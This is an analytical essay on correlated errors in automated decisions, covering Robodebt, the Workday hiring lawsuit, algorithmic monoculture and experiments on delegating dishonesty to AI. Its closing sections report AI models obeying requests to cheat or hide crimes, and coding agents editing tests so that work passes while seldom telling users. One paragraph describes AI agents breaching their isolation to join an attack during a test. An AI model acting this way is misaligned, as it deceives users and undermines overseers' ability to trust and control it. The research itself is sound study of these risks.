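| 1 | 10 | about 99 |

Suppose each of 1,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more errors is less than one in a million. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 decisions are wrong and a 99% chance that none are. The danger comes from applying one rule to every decision, not from the number of decisions. With 100,000 independent decisions, we would expect 1,000 errors, give or take about 31, which is proportionately a much smaller variation than with 1,000 decisions.

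But the expected number of errors is the same in every row of the table. Each person also faces the same 1% risk, so nobody can complain in advance that a shared program puts her in more danger than a group of independent officials would. Anyone who wants a stricter standard for the program also has to explain why a small chance of disaster is worse than regular small numbers of mistakes.

Robodebt doesn't match the model exactly, because averaging was bound to misjudge many people with irregular earnings. It very likely made more errors than officers who checked with employers, and if so, it fails the parity argument's first premise. It is still useful evidence of what happens when many errors occur at once.

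### When many errors at once do more harm

One possible premise is that harm grows faster than the number of errors. If harm rose with the square of the number, ten times as many errors would do a hundred times as much harm. The expected harm would then be:

expected harm = variance + (expected errors)²

This comes to about 110 for independent errors and 10,000 for perfectly correlated ones, so the shared program would be about 91 times worse despite making the same number of errors on average.

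Harm probably doesn't usually grow like this. A false debt of A$4,000 is about as frightening for a family whether or not the neighbours have one too. Charities may be able to feed ten families who have lost their benefits but not ten thousand, which is a reason to expect some acceleration. However, victims can also benefit from there being many of them. The summary of the Federal Court of Australia's first settlement decision, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), credits the class action with enabling about 394,000 people to recover compensation. One person with a false debt of A$2,000 could hardly have afforded to sue the government alone.

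The premise that mass errors overwhelm appeals is more convincing. Suppose a tribunal can correct 50 errors before they do lasting damage. If 1,000 decisions have independent errors, the tribunal will almost certainly be able to correct them all. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 errors, of which 950 would go uncorrected:

expected uncorrected errors = 0.01 × 950 = 9.5

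The shared program is now worse even if every uncorrected error does the same harm. Robodebt put the system under this kind of strain. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, and it had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

The main problem in Australia was how the department responded to successful appeals, not a shortage of appeals. Tribunal members correctly rejected averaging in cases they heard, but the department treated each ruling as if it concerned only one person. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily use them. When the same faulty rule applies to everyone, appeals can be more effective, because one success should be enough to correct every case. This works only if the government has to apply each ruling to everyone it affects.

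A third premise is that a fast program can do enormous damage before anyone finds the fault. The government first planned to examine 866,857 mismatches. Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed about 43 years to get through them, and a program sending 20,000 letters a week would have needed about 43 weeks. If a fault took 12 weeks to find, the officers would have reviewed about 4,600 files by then and the program would have sent 240,000 letters.

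This is a strong reason to start small and wait for the results. The department began with a limited release, the last part involving about 1,000 people, but moved to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its earlier trials. Late discovery can't explain what happened next, because lawyers had identified the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, and by January 2017 anyone who read a newspaper could have known that the debts were unreliable.

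A defender of parity can accept the points about appeals and late discovery and still hold the second premise. These points show that a shared program may do more total harm than officials who make the same number of errors, in which case the first premise is false of that program. If so, a government can't establish parity by comparing error rates alone. It must also show how quickly it would notice a fault, stop the program and undo the damage.

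Someone who rejects the second premise would have to say that a 1% chance of 1,000 equal harms is worse than ten near-certain ones, even after counting every effect on appeals, services and public trust. That preference would be hard to justify to the ten people who would suffer for it, although many people do especially dread disasters.

### Whether programs are easier to correct

A shared program may also have an advantage, because one correction applies to every later decision. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Mullainathan (2019) contrasts two studies of racial bias. In one, people with nearly identical résumés applied for jobs under the names Jamal and Brendan. The other, which he helped conduct, examined the American health program that underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

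The résumé study found bias on average but could not show that any one firm was at fault, and training people to overcome unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. For the health program, his team and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would fix the bias. Many health systems accepted the team's offer of free help, according to his account, which also appears in Deccan Herald as *Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people*. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that an algorithm has to specify its task more precisely than people usually do, so investigators can examine its decisions in ways that are impossible with a human mind. They add that this requires the right changes to law and regulation.

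Robodebt supports the technical part of Mullainathan's argument. Nobody needed to see the code to find the fault, since the example of the woman who earned A$26,000 reveals it. Once the government decided to stop relying on averages alone, it didn't have to change the habits of thousands of officers one by one.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, carried out something like an audit of the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules accurately reflected the law. Department employees had a good deal of input into his report, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. This was worse than having no audit, because it gave ministers an answer to their critics.

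This happened partly because officials misled the people who were supposed to check the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply, and a later reply wrongly suggested that the scheme had changed since then. The report also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, told Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it.

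The commission called both officials' conduct serious and corrupt, but it did not refer them for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption. One of them was Scott Morrison, who had put the scheme forward as a minister and later became prime minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

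Incentives probably mattered as much as dishonesty. Even when a program is easy to correct, its owner can have a strong reason not to correct it. The makers of the health program had not meant to produce biased results, and their customers wanted a better version. But the Australian government was counting on the money that averaging appeared to recover, and would lose much of the expected saving if it corrected the rule.

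The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and a legal framework under which departments would make the rules and algorithms behind those decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and giving public servants a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle. Publishing the rule would probably have helped most in the Robodebt case, because outsiders could have tested it without relying on officials to tell the truth.

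### Whether this was a machine's error at all

Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and the scheme used no machine learning. A researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* says that the machine did not fail, and blames people for misjudging what it could do. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, call for institutions to have a strong culture of ethics and systems of accountability. On this view, the scandal is evidence of bad government and has very little bearing on the standards we should set for machines.

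The objection is right about blame. The program did what its designers intended, and people chose the rule, ignored the lawyers and kept the scheme going. The mistake also didn't depend on automation. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, which also relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. A thousand clerks applying the same bad rule will make correlated errors, just as a program does.

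But automation made the policy far more harmful. The government could not have pursued hundreds of thousands of people so cheaply if an officer had had to contact each of them and their employers. Automation also removed the officers, who were the most likely to notice when a debt made no sense. The scale argument therefore applies to any rule that an institution uses on many people with few checks, and computers make such rules much cheaper to apply.

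The department also held its program to a lower standard than its own staff. Officers used to look for evidence of what a person had earned and when, but the program could raise a debt without any. Requiring the same evidence from both would have stopped most of the false debts, so critics of Robodebt didn't need to hold machines to a higher standard than people.

There was no responsibility gap either, though it took years to establish who knew what. In 2021 the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and it was more inclined to see a massive blunder than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence. The 2026 settlement includes compensation for a claim of misfeasance in public office, the knowing or reckless misuse of official powers, although the claim never went to trial. When the records are hidden, an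 automated system can seem to have no one responsible for it even if several people knew exactly what it was doing.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people made more of the decisions than in Robodebt. Tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often reclaimed a whole year's childcare allowance because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. A self-learning program that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk helped select claims for checking, but officials did the checking. The courts upheld the harsh rule they applied until 2019. The program made the injustice more discriminatory, but the rule would have ruined families without it. The Australian politician Bill Shorten (2021) contrasted the resignation of the entire Dutch government with Australia's failure to sanction a single minister. The Dutch government accepted responsibility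 publicly, but it resigned only two months before an election, and the same prime minister stayed in office afterwards.

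## Hiring software and errors that many decisions share

One government ran Robodebt, so its false debts had a common cause. Employers choose their staff separately, but many buy recruitment software from the same company, so a fault in that software could count against the same applicant at all of them. The main legal test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit against a company that sells such software. As of November 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

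### What Mobley alleges and how Workday answers

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. One job at Hewlett Packard had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His remaining legal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

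Workday answered that it only sells software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin, held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of rejecting applicants. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision, but Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part. Lin saw no legal basis for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person. She dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency.

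Lin asked Workday to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be guilty of intentional discrimination, and if the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for it. The gap would be only in legal responsibility, since the vendor would obviously be morally to blame. Lin's ruling closes the gap without holding software to a higher standard than a human agent.

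In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period, so the group could include hundreds of millions of people. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin replied that even if the applicants had alleged widespread discrimination, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

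In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as employment gaps (CNA, *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*). In September the applicants asked her to certify a class action covering age, sex, disability and race (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and also asked her to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027.

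### What the evidence can show so far

The applicants' case rests partly on statistics. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, they claim that rejections of Black applicants differed from what chance would predict by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15. If the calculations are right, chance is not a plausible explanation. But we can't tell from these figures how large the gap is or what caused it.

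Suppose a million white and a million Black people apply, and employers reject 90% of the white applicants. If they rejected about 90.75% of the Black applicants, the gap would be 18 standard deviations from equality. With only 10,000 people in each group, the gap would have to be more than six percentage points to reach 18 standard deviations. The smaller gap could still matter a great deal, because it would mean 7,500 extra rejections, but a court would need to know whether the software produced it. Workday says the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and had no data on age.

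Mobley's own record also has more than one possible explanation. If a qualified applicant has an independent 5% chance of an interview with each application, the chance of getting none in 100 applications is about 0.6%. If the chance of an interview is 2%, that figure rises to about 13%, and many applicants would get no interviews even if the decisions shared no fault. Lin found the rejections suggestive when combined with their timing and the alleged bias in Workday's training data, but at that stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

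In its reply, Workday points out that the applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features were shutting these applicants out, we would expect them to do better where the features were off. But people who join a lawsuit over repeated rejections are a poor sample. A better test would compare similarly qualified older and younger applicants, both where the features were on and where they were off.

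The applicants can sue as a class only if their cases have enough in common, which would also make their moral complaint serious. Workday says two different companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. If that is right, someone rejected by one employer has a better chance with the next. The applicants say the same screening logic is used across employers, in which case a single flaw could harm all of their applications.

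### How one person can fail everywhere

Employers that use the same hiring software can all reject the same person because of one error, without coordinating. Suppose a program that compares résumés with job postings doesn't count an army logistics officer's work as experience of running warehouses. It may give her a low score for every warehouse job she applies for. Each employer sees only one apparently weak applicant, and she gets no explanation for her rejections, so nobody has enough information to notice the mistake.

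Now suppose that ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the share of qualified applicants whom all ten reject is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, an applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them is 30%. The average applicant gets three wrongful rejections whether or not the employers share a model, as in the earlier calculation about welfare decisions, but sharing one makes the rejections all fall on the same people. The table shows what happens if the employers are split evenly between several models whose errors are independent.

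| Models in use | Qualified applicants whom all ten employers reject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 0.0006% |

A second vendor would therefore help a good deal, provided that its program made different mistakes.

These figures don't measure unemployment, because when one applicant is turned down for a job, another usually gets it. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg modelled this competition in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024). In their model, a shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice of employer, because an applicant rated highly by one employer is rated highly by all of them. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about errors, it also leads employers to choose worse applicants overall. Some applicants therefore gain from a shared algorithm, but a qualified applicant can still be rejected by every employer that uses it.

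### When arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman ask whether an arbitrary decision by an algorithm wrongs the person it affects. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason usually doesn't wrong them, unless there are special circumstances such as discrimination against a protected group.
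2. If many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, one arbitrary feature can exclude a person from a large part of the job market.
3. Losing so many opportunities is a serious harm, which calls for a good justification.
4. An arbitrary feature of an algorithm is not a good justification.
5. Therefore, exclusion on this scale can wrong a person even if no single rejection does.

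The logistics officer has no right to a job at any particular company, and a company that chooses its staff foolishly mostly harms itself. These points support Premise 1, though it may seem too kind to employers because she would feel badly treated by a company that misread her résumé. If every arbitrary rejection were a wrong, we would also have to condemn a recruiter who stops reading after the first fifty good applications.

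Ten decisions that are each acceptable can add up to a wrong. If one landlord refuses to rent to people with red hair, they can live elsewhere, but if every landlord refuses, they have no home. It is harder to decide whom to blame, since each employer may not know what software the others use. The vendor does know how widely it sells its product, so it is the obvious party to check whether the product keeps rejecting the same qualified people, and its customers could demand proof that it has checked.

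Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness, so that one model doesn't always exclude the same people. Suppose each of the ten employers independently interviews a random one in ten of the applicants whom the shared model rejects. The chance that all ten still pass over a wrongly rejected applicant is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the share of qualified people excluded everywhere falls from 30% to about 10.5%. The drawback is that each employer also interviews a tenth of the applicants whom the model was right to reject. That seems acceptable for a first interview, but random selection would be a poor way to choose a surgeon.

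### Whether human prejudice does the same

People excluded others from whole professions long before hiring software existed. If every recruiter in a town distrusts applicants with a foreign accent, those applicants will fail everywhere, and replacing the recruiters with one shared program may not make things worse. The figure of 6 in a million is an unfair comparison because it holds only if human errors are independent.

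This shows that Creel and Hellman's argument applies to people as well as machines, but it doesn't refute the argument. When a town's recruiters share a prejudice, they also do wrong. The reply works better against someone who wants to ban shared software but ignore shared prejudice, since that would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. An applicant who met prejudice at one company could therefore often find less of it at another. This would no longer be possible if all 108 companies adopted a program trained on decisions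 from the most discriminatory of them, although adopting a fair program might remove the prejudice.

Prejudice also tends to affect recognisable groups, whose members can organise and, in many countries, sue. A program may exclude people who have nothing in common except an unusual résumé layout. Mobley's lawyers can argue about race, age, sex and disability because the law protects those characteristics. The logistics officer would probably have no claim, even if every warehouse in the country turned her down for the same bad reason.

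### How often systems fail the same people

Creel joined Rishi Bommasani and colleagues in an early attempt to measure this effect, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They called it outcome homogenisation, the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker, and measured it as a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if errors were independent

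A ratio of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. Sharing one model gives a ratio of about 51,000 in the example of ten employers but only 3.3 with two employers, so ratios for different numbers of employers are hard to compare. The researchers found that training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenisation, usually more for individuals than for racial or other groups. An audit that looks only at group averages could therefore miss much of the problem. When the systems shared a general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. The models of 2022 are now old, so these findings are best read as evidence that the effect can occur.

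In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models on two large sets of test questions and had some models rate how well résumés matched jobs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

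Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met might choose the same one. Researchers would have to give people the same questions to show that models are more alike than people. But Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This weakens the case for using several vendors to protect applicants, since programs from different vendors may still reject many of the same people.

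Copies of one model can fail together on a much larger scale. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Unlike ten employers using the same software, the agents could influence one another as well as sharing the same tendencies. They did not all behave alike, since about 500 did not join. Still, it would have been a serious mistake to treat them as 1,200 independent safeguards against misconduct.

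### When a more accurate program makes hiring worse

So far the shared program has been no more accurate than the recruiters it replaced. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can end up with worse staff overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters.

In a small example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates, two suitable and one unsuitable. Each firm is equally likely to choose first, and the other chooses from the remaining two. The firms can rank the candidates with their own recruiters, who make independent errors, or with a shared algorithm.

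| Where the unsuitable candidate is ranked | By a recruiter | By the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 40% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

The algorithm is better because it is half as likely to rank the unsuitable candidate first and at least as likely to rank that candidate last. But if both firms use it, they hire its top two candidates, and the unsuitable one is among them 50% of the time.

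If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the unsuitable candidate 20% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm's recruiter makes a fresh comparison between the unsuitable candidate and the remaining suitable one. The recruiter gets this wrong 35% of the time, which is the 20% chance of ranking the unsuitable candidate first plus half of the 30% chance of ranking that candidate second. The total is:

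0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 48%

The firm that chooses second benefits from an independent opinion, and it loses that benefit when both firms use the same ranking. Yet neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiters. The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring the unsuitable candidate, averaged over the cases where it chooses first and where it chooses second.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
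|---|---|---|
| A recruiter | 24% | 25.75% |
| The algorithm | 17% | 25% |

The algorithm lowers each firm's risk whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with a 25% risk instead of 24%.

The loss is small in this example and would vanish if the algorithm were much better. If the algorithm ranked the unsuitable candidate in the top two only 25% of the time, the firms would hire that candidate about half as often as with recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can make worse hires when they share a more accurate algorithm, but nobody has established how often real hiring markets meet their conditions.

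Their result is nevertheless a problem for the parity principle. Each firm can truthfully say that the algorithm ranks candidates better than its recruiter, and can show that switching lowers its own risk of a bad hire. But after both firms switch, they make more bad hires in total than before. A regulator who tested the software one employer at a time would approve it every time, and would find the harm only by comparing the whole market with and without it.

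## Experiments on cheating through a machine

People may find it easier to do something they know is wrong through a machine than to do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using 13 experiments grouped into four studies. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports more than 8,000 participants.

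### From die rolls to a dial

The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll, reports it, and earns 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. In the original version the roll is private, so nobody can tell whether a particular report is a lie. Köbis and colleagues showed the rolls on a computer screen instead, which tends to make people more honest but reveals exactly who cheated. Everyone saw the same ten rolls. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

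In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report them. One group with a program wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is a two, report a six". A second group chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program on: an honest set, one with occasional cheating and one with only sixes. A third group set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The second study, with 801 participants, was the same except that people offered a program could still report for themselves.

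| How participants reported | Honest, both studies (about) | 95% interval, first study | Honest if choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% | 90–98% | almost never |
| Wrote explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | almost never |
| Chose training data | 50% | 43–60% | 33% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% | 8–19% | 14% |

In the second study, about half of the people who could use a program did so, and the percentages cover only them, so that study alone can't show whether the program made people dishonest or dishonest people chose the program. The first study doesn't have this problem. The researchers had expected more people to hand over the task when they could train the program or set it a goal, but about half did so with every method. People apparently didn't seek a discreet way to cheat, though many used one when they had it.

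The last column of the table, calculated from the design, is a reason for caution about the 15%. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so even a participant who turned it slightly away from accuracy counted as cheating. But participants were not choosing at random. According to the press release, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28% of everyone who used it, twice what chance would produce. The main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers instead of counting honest people. The fall in honesty is real, but part of the gap between choosing data and setting a goal may be because the dial offered more ways to be slightly dishonest.

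A more awkward objection is that the researchers built the dial. A participant who sees "maximize profit" on it may reasonably wonder whether profit is a permitted aim, whereas someone who types a six after seeing a two knows she is making a false report. If many participants wondered whether profit was permitted, the experiment partly measured how they understood the rules. The results held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial to show how much it prioritised profit, but the new labels still offered profit as an option.

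### Profiting without stating the lie

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Most people want to see themselves as honest and to seem honest to others. Writing "if the roll is a two, report a six" is an explicit instruction to lie. Someone who instead turns a dial towards profit can get the same money without specifying how the program should earn it, and can tell herself that she never asked for a false report.

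The researchers connect this with what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. In his theory, people usually refrain from wrongdoing because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can suppress that self-condemnation. They can, for example, give the act a milder name, blame the victim, treat someone else as responsible or ignore the consequences. The dial seems to allow at least two of these, since "maximize profit" sounds better than "lie about the die" and the program makes the false report.

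Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that AI creates a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. If distance explains the result, it must be distance from the lie, rather than the kind that makes victims count for less. The only loser in the die-roll task was whoever funded the research, who was equally remote whether people reported for themselves or through a program.

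Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell, from 95% to 75%, among people who had to write explicit rules. The researchers hadn't expected this. It may be easier to cheat by writing a rule, which takes one decision, than by reporting ten rolls, which means lying repeatedly with the true number in view. Telling a program to lie may also feel less like lying. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

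Participants also answered questions about how guilty and responsible they felt, but Köbis and colleagues found no clear interpretation of the answers. The link with Bandura is therefore plausible but untested, because his theory is about feelings of guilt and the experiment measured conduct. Part of the difficulty may be that only five per cent of the 152 people who reported for themselves cheated, or about eight people, which is too few for a useful comparison of guilt. Those eight were also willing to lie outright, so they may not feel guilt as other people do.

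Whatever the participants felt, those who turned the dial all the way to profit seem no less responsible than those who wrote a rule to report only sixes. The program only reported die rolls, so it could raise the profit only by misreporting them, and anyone who thought about it briefly could have foreseen that. Those who moved the dial by one position have a slightly better excuse, since it was less obvious what the program would do.

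Outside the laboratory, a vague goal can be innocent, because there are usually honest ways to make money. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing algorithm that urged drivers to move elsewhere to create an artificial shortage and raise prices. A manager who asked for more profit may not have foreseen this. But if she learns of it and leaves the algorithm running, she is in much the same position as the participant who turned the dial to the end.

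### When people refuse and machines obey

In the first two studies, participants were never asked to set a goal for another person, so the results can't show whether people cheat more through machines than through people. Goals given to people can also leave the method open, as when a sales manager demands that her staff double their revenue. The third study made a fairer comparison. Its 390 participants each wrote instructions, in their own words, for both a human agent and a chatbot. By the participants' own account of what they had meant, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those for people and those for the chatbot.

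The fourth study replaced the die roll with a tax declaration. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. In this task, the 695 participants in the analysis wanted the chatbot to declare slightly less of their income than a human agent, 82.9% on average compared with 85.0%. For someone who had earned a dollar, the gap was worth less than one cent in tax. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points could matter a great deal to a national tax authority, which is true if the effect carries over to real tax returns. However, independent readers saw no difference in honesty between the instructions written for people and those written for machines.

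A much larger difference appeared when the agents carried out the instructions. The press release gives the rates at which people and GPT-4 obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The more recent closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open model Llama 3.3, also complied with most such requests. Human agents who refused usually reported the rolls honestly. The wording of the instructions didn't explain the difference between people and machines, because the pattern was the same when the researchers gave each the instructions meant for the other.

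Machines can increase cheating even if people request it no more often, because they comply more often than human agents do. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 participants, or about 14%, asked the chatbot for full cheating. At that rate, if 1,000 people delegated, about 140 would ask for full cheating. Human agents would carry out about 59 of those requests and GPT-4 about 130. The total could rise further because machines make delegation easier, so more people would do it.

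The human agents had less to lose by refusing than most employees do. An agent earned 5 cents for each report that matched what whoever wrote the instruction wanted. If that person wanted ten sixes and only two were rolled, an honest agent would earn 10 cents instead of 50. The researchers chose no more than one in four instructions for payment, so refusing cost at most about 10 cents on average. Köbis told Scientific American that the tasks get "to the core of many ethical dilemmas", and behaviour in the die-roll task does predict real conduct such as fare-dodging. But an employee who could lose her job might well obey more often than 42% of the time. Australian officials went on applying Robodebt's averaging rule for years after lawyers had doubted it.

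The results also show a weakness in the usual way of testing whether machines perform as well as people. Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so a test that used only honest instructions would have found them equally good. A tax program could make as few mistakes as an accountant but do more harm by filing false returns that the accountant would refuse to file. Expecting the program to refuse as often as the accountant would hold both to the same standard.

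### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues tested three messages meant to make the models more honest. One was a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, another said that misreporting is a form of dishonesty, and the strictest forbade misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each message either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the user's request.

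In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of the messages. The other three models kept complying with most requests unless the researchers put the outright ban at the end of the user's request. The ban was also the most effective message in the tax task, although milder messages worked better there than in the die-roll task. This is discouraging, because somebody who wants to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to her own request. A company that sells tax software could add one automatically, but it would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

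### What newer models do

All four models are several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the die-roll or tax experiments with 2026 models, so the best evidence comes from tests of other kinds of wrongdoing. In one, *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive orders an AI agent to help hide crimes committed for the company's profit. Twelve of the 16 models followed the orders in at least half of their ten runs. Amazon's Nova 2 always obeyed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had obeyed 98% of the requests to cheat on die rolls, so a model may refuse to cover up a serious crime and still tell small lies for money.

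Other tests also find wide variation. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, such as a sales executive's demand for confidential customer data. A forum post, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, describes tests of whether 16 models would take actions that their own makers' policies forbade. The rates ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. If these results are even roughly right, a developer whose model usually obeys can't call this unavoidable, because a competitor's model usually refuses.

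Some newer models also cheat when nobody has asked them to. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers gave AI agents coding tasks that could not be completed honestly because one of the tests was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, for example by editing the test, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. When agents cheated, they clearly explained the conflict to the user only 27% of the time. Asking a model about its intentions is a poor safeguard, since GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers described dilemmas to it.

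This changes what we can infer about the person who set the goal. In the die-roll task, that person could work out that more profit meant lying, but a programmer who asks for working code may want an honest answer and get a rigged one. How much the programmer is to blame depends on what she had reason to expect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) reports how often 12 models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints when they had to meet performance targets. The rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models broke constraints in at least a quarter of cases. If a company knows this but sets an AI agent a demanding sales target and never checks the agent's methods, it is careless even if it wanted every sale to be honest.

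The wording of a goal can affect the machine as well as the person who sets it. In an experiment described in *CheatBench* (2026), agents cheated much less at chess after researchers changed one sentence to ask them to show their ability against other players rather than beat the best chess programs. Explicit reminders about honesty often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. Newer models were not consistently more honest. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than the later GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

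### Delegating to another person

People delegated to each other to avoid responsibility long before they could delegate to machines. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got much less when participants hired agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to pick the agents who gave least, so they could get a selfish result without choosing a selfish amount themselves. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who could choose agents by their past die-roll reports also preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

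Delegation doesn't always make outcomes more selfish, though. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let participants choose whether to decide how much money to give or leave the decision to an agent. Those who decided for themselves gave less than the agents did. Perhaps people who are comfortable being selfish feel no need for an agent. If so, delegation matters most for people who want the money but would be ashamed to take it openly.

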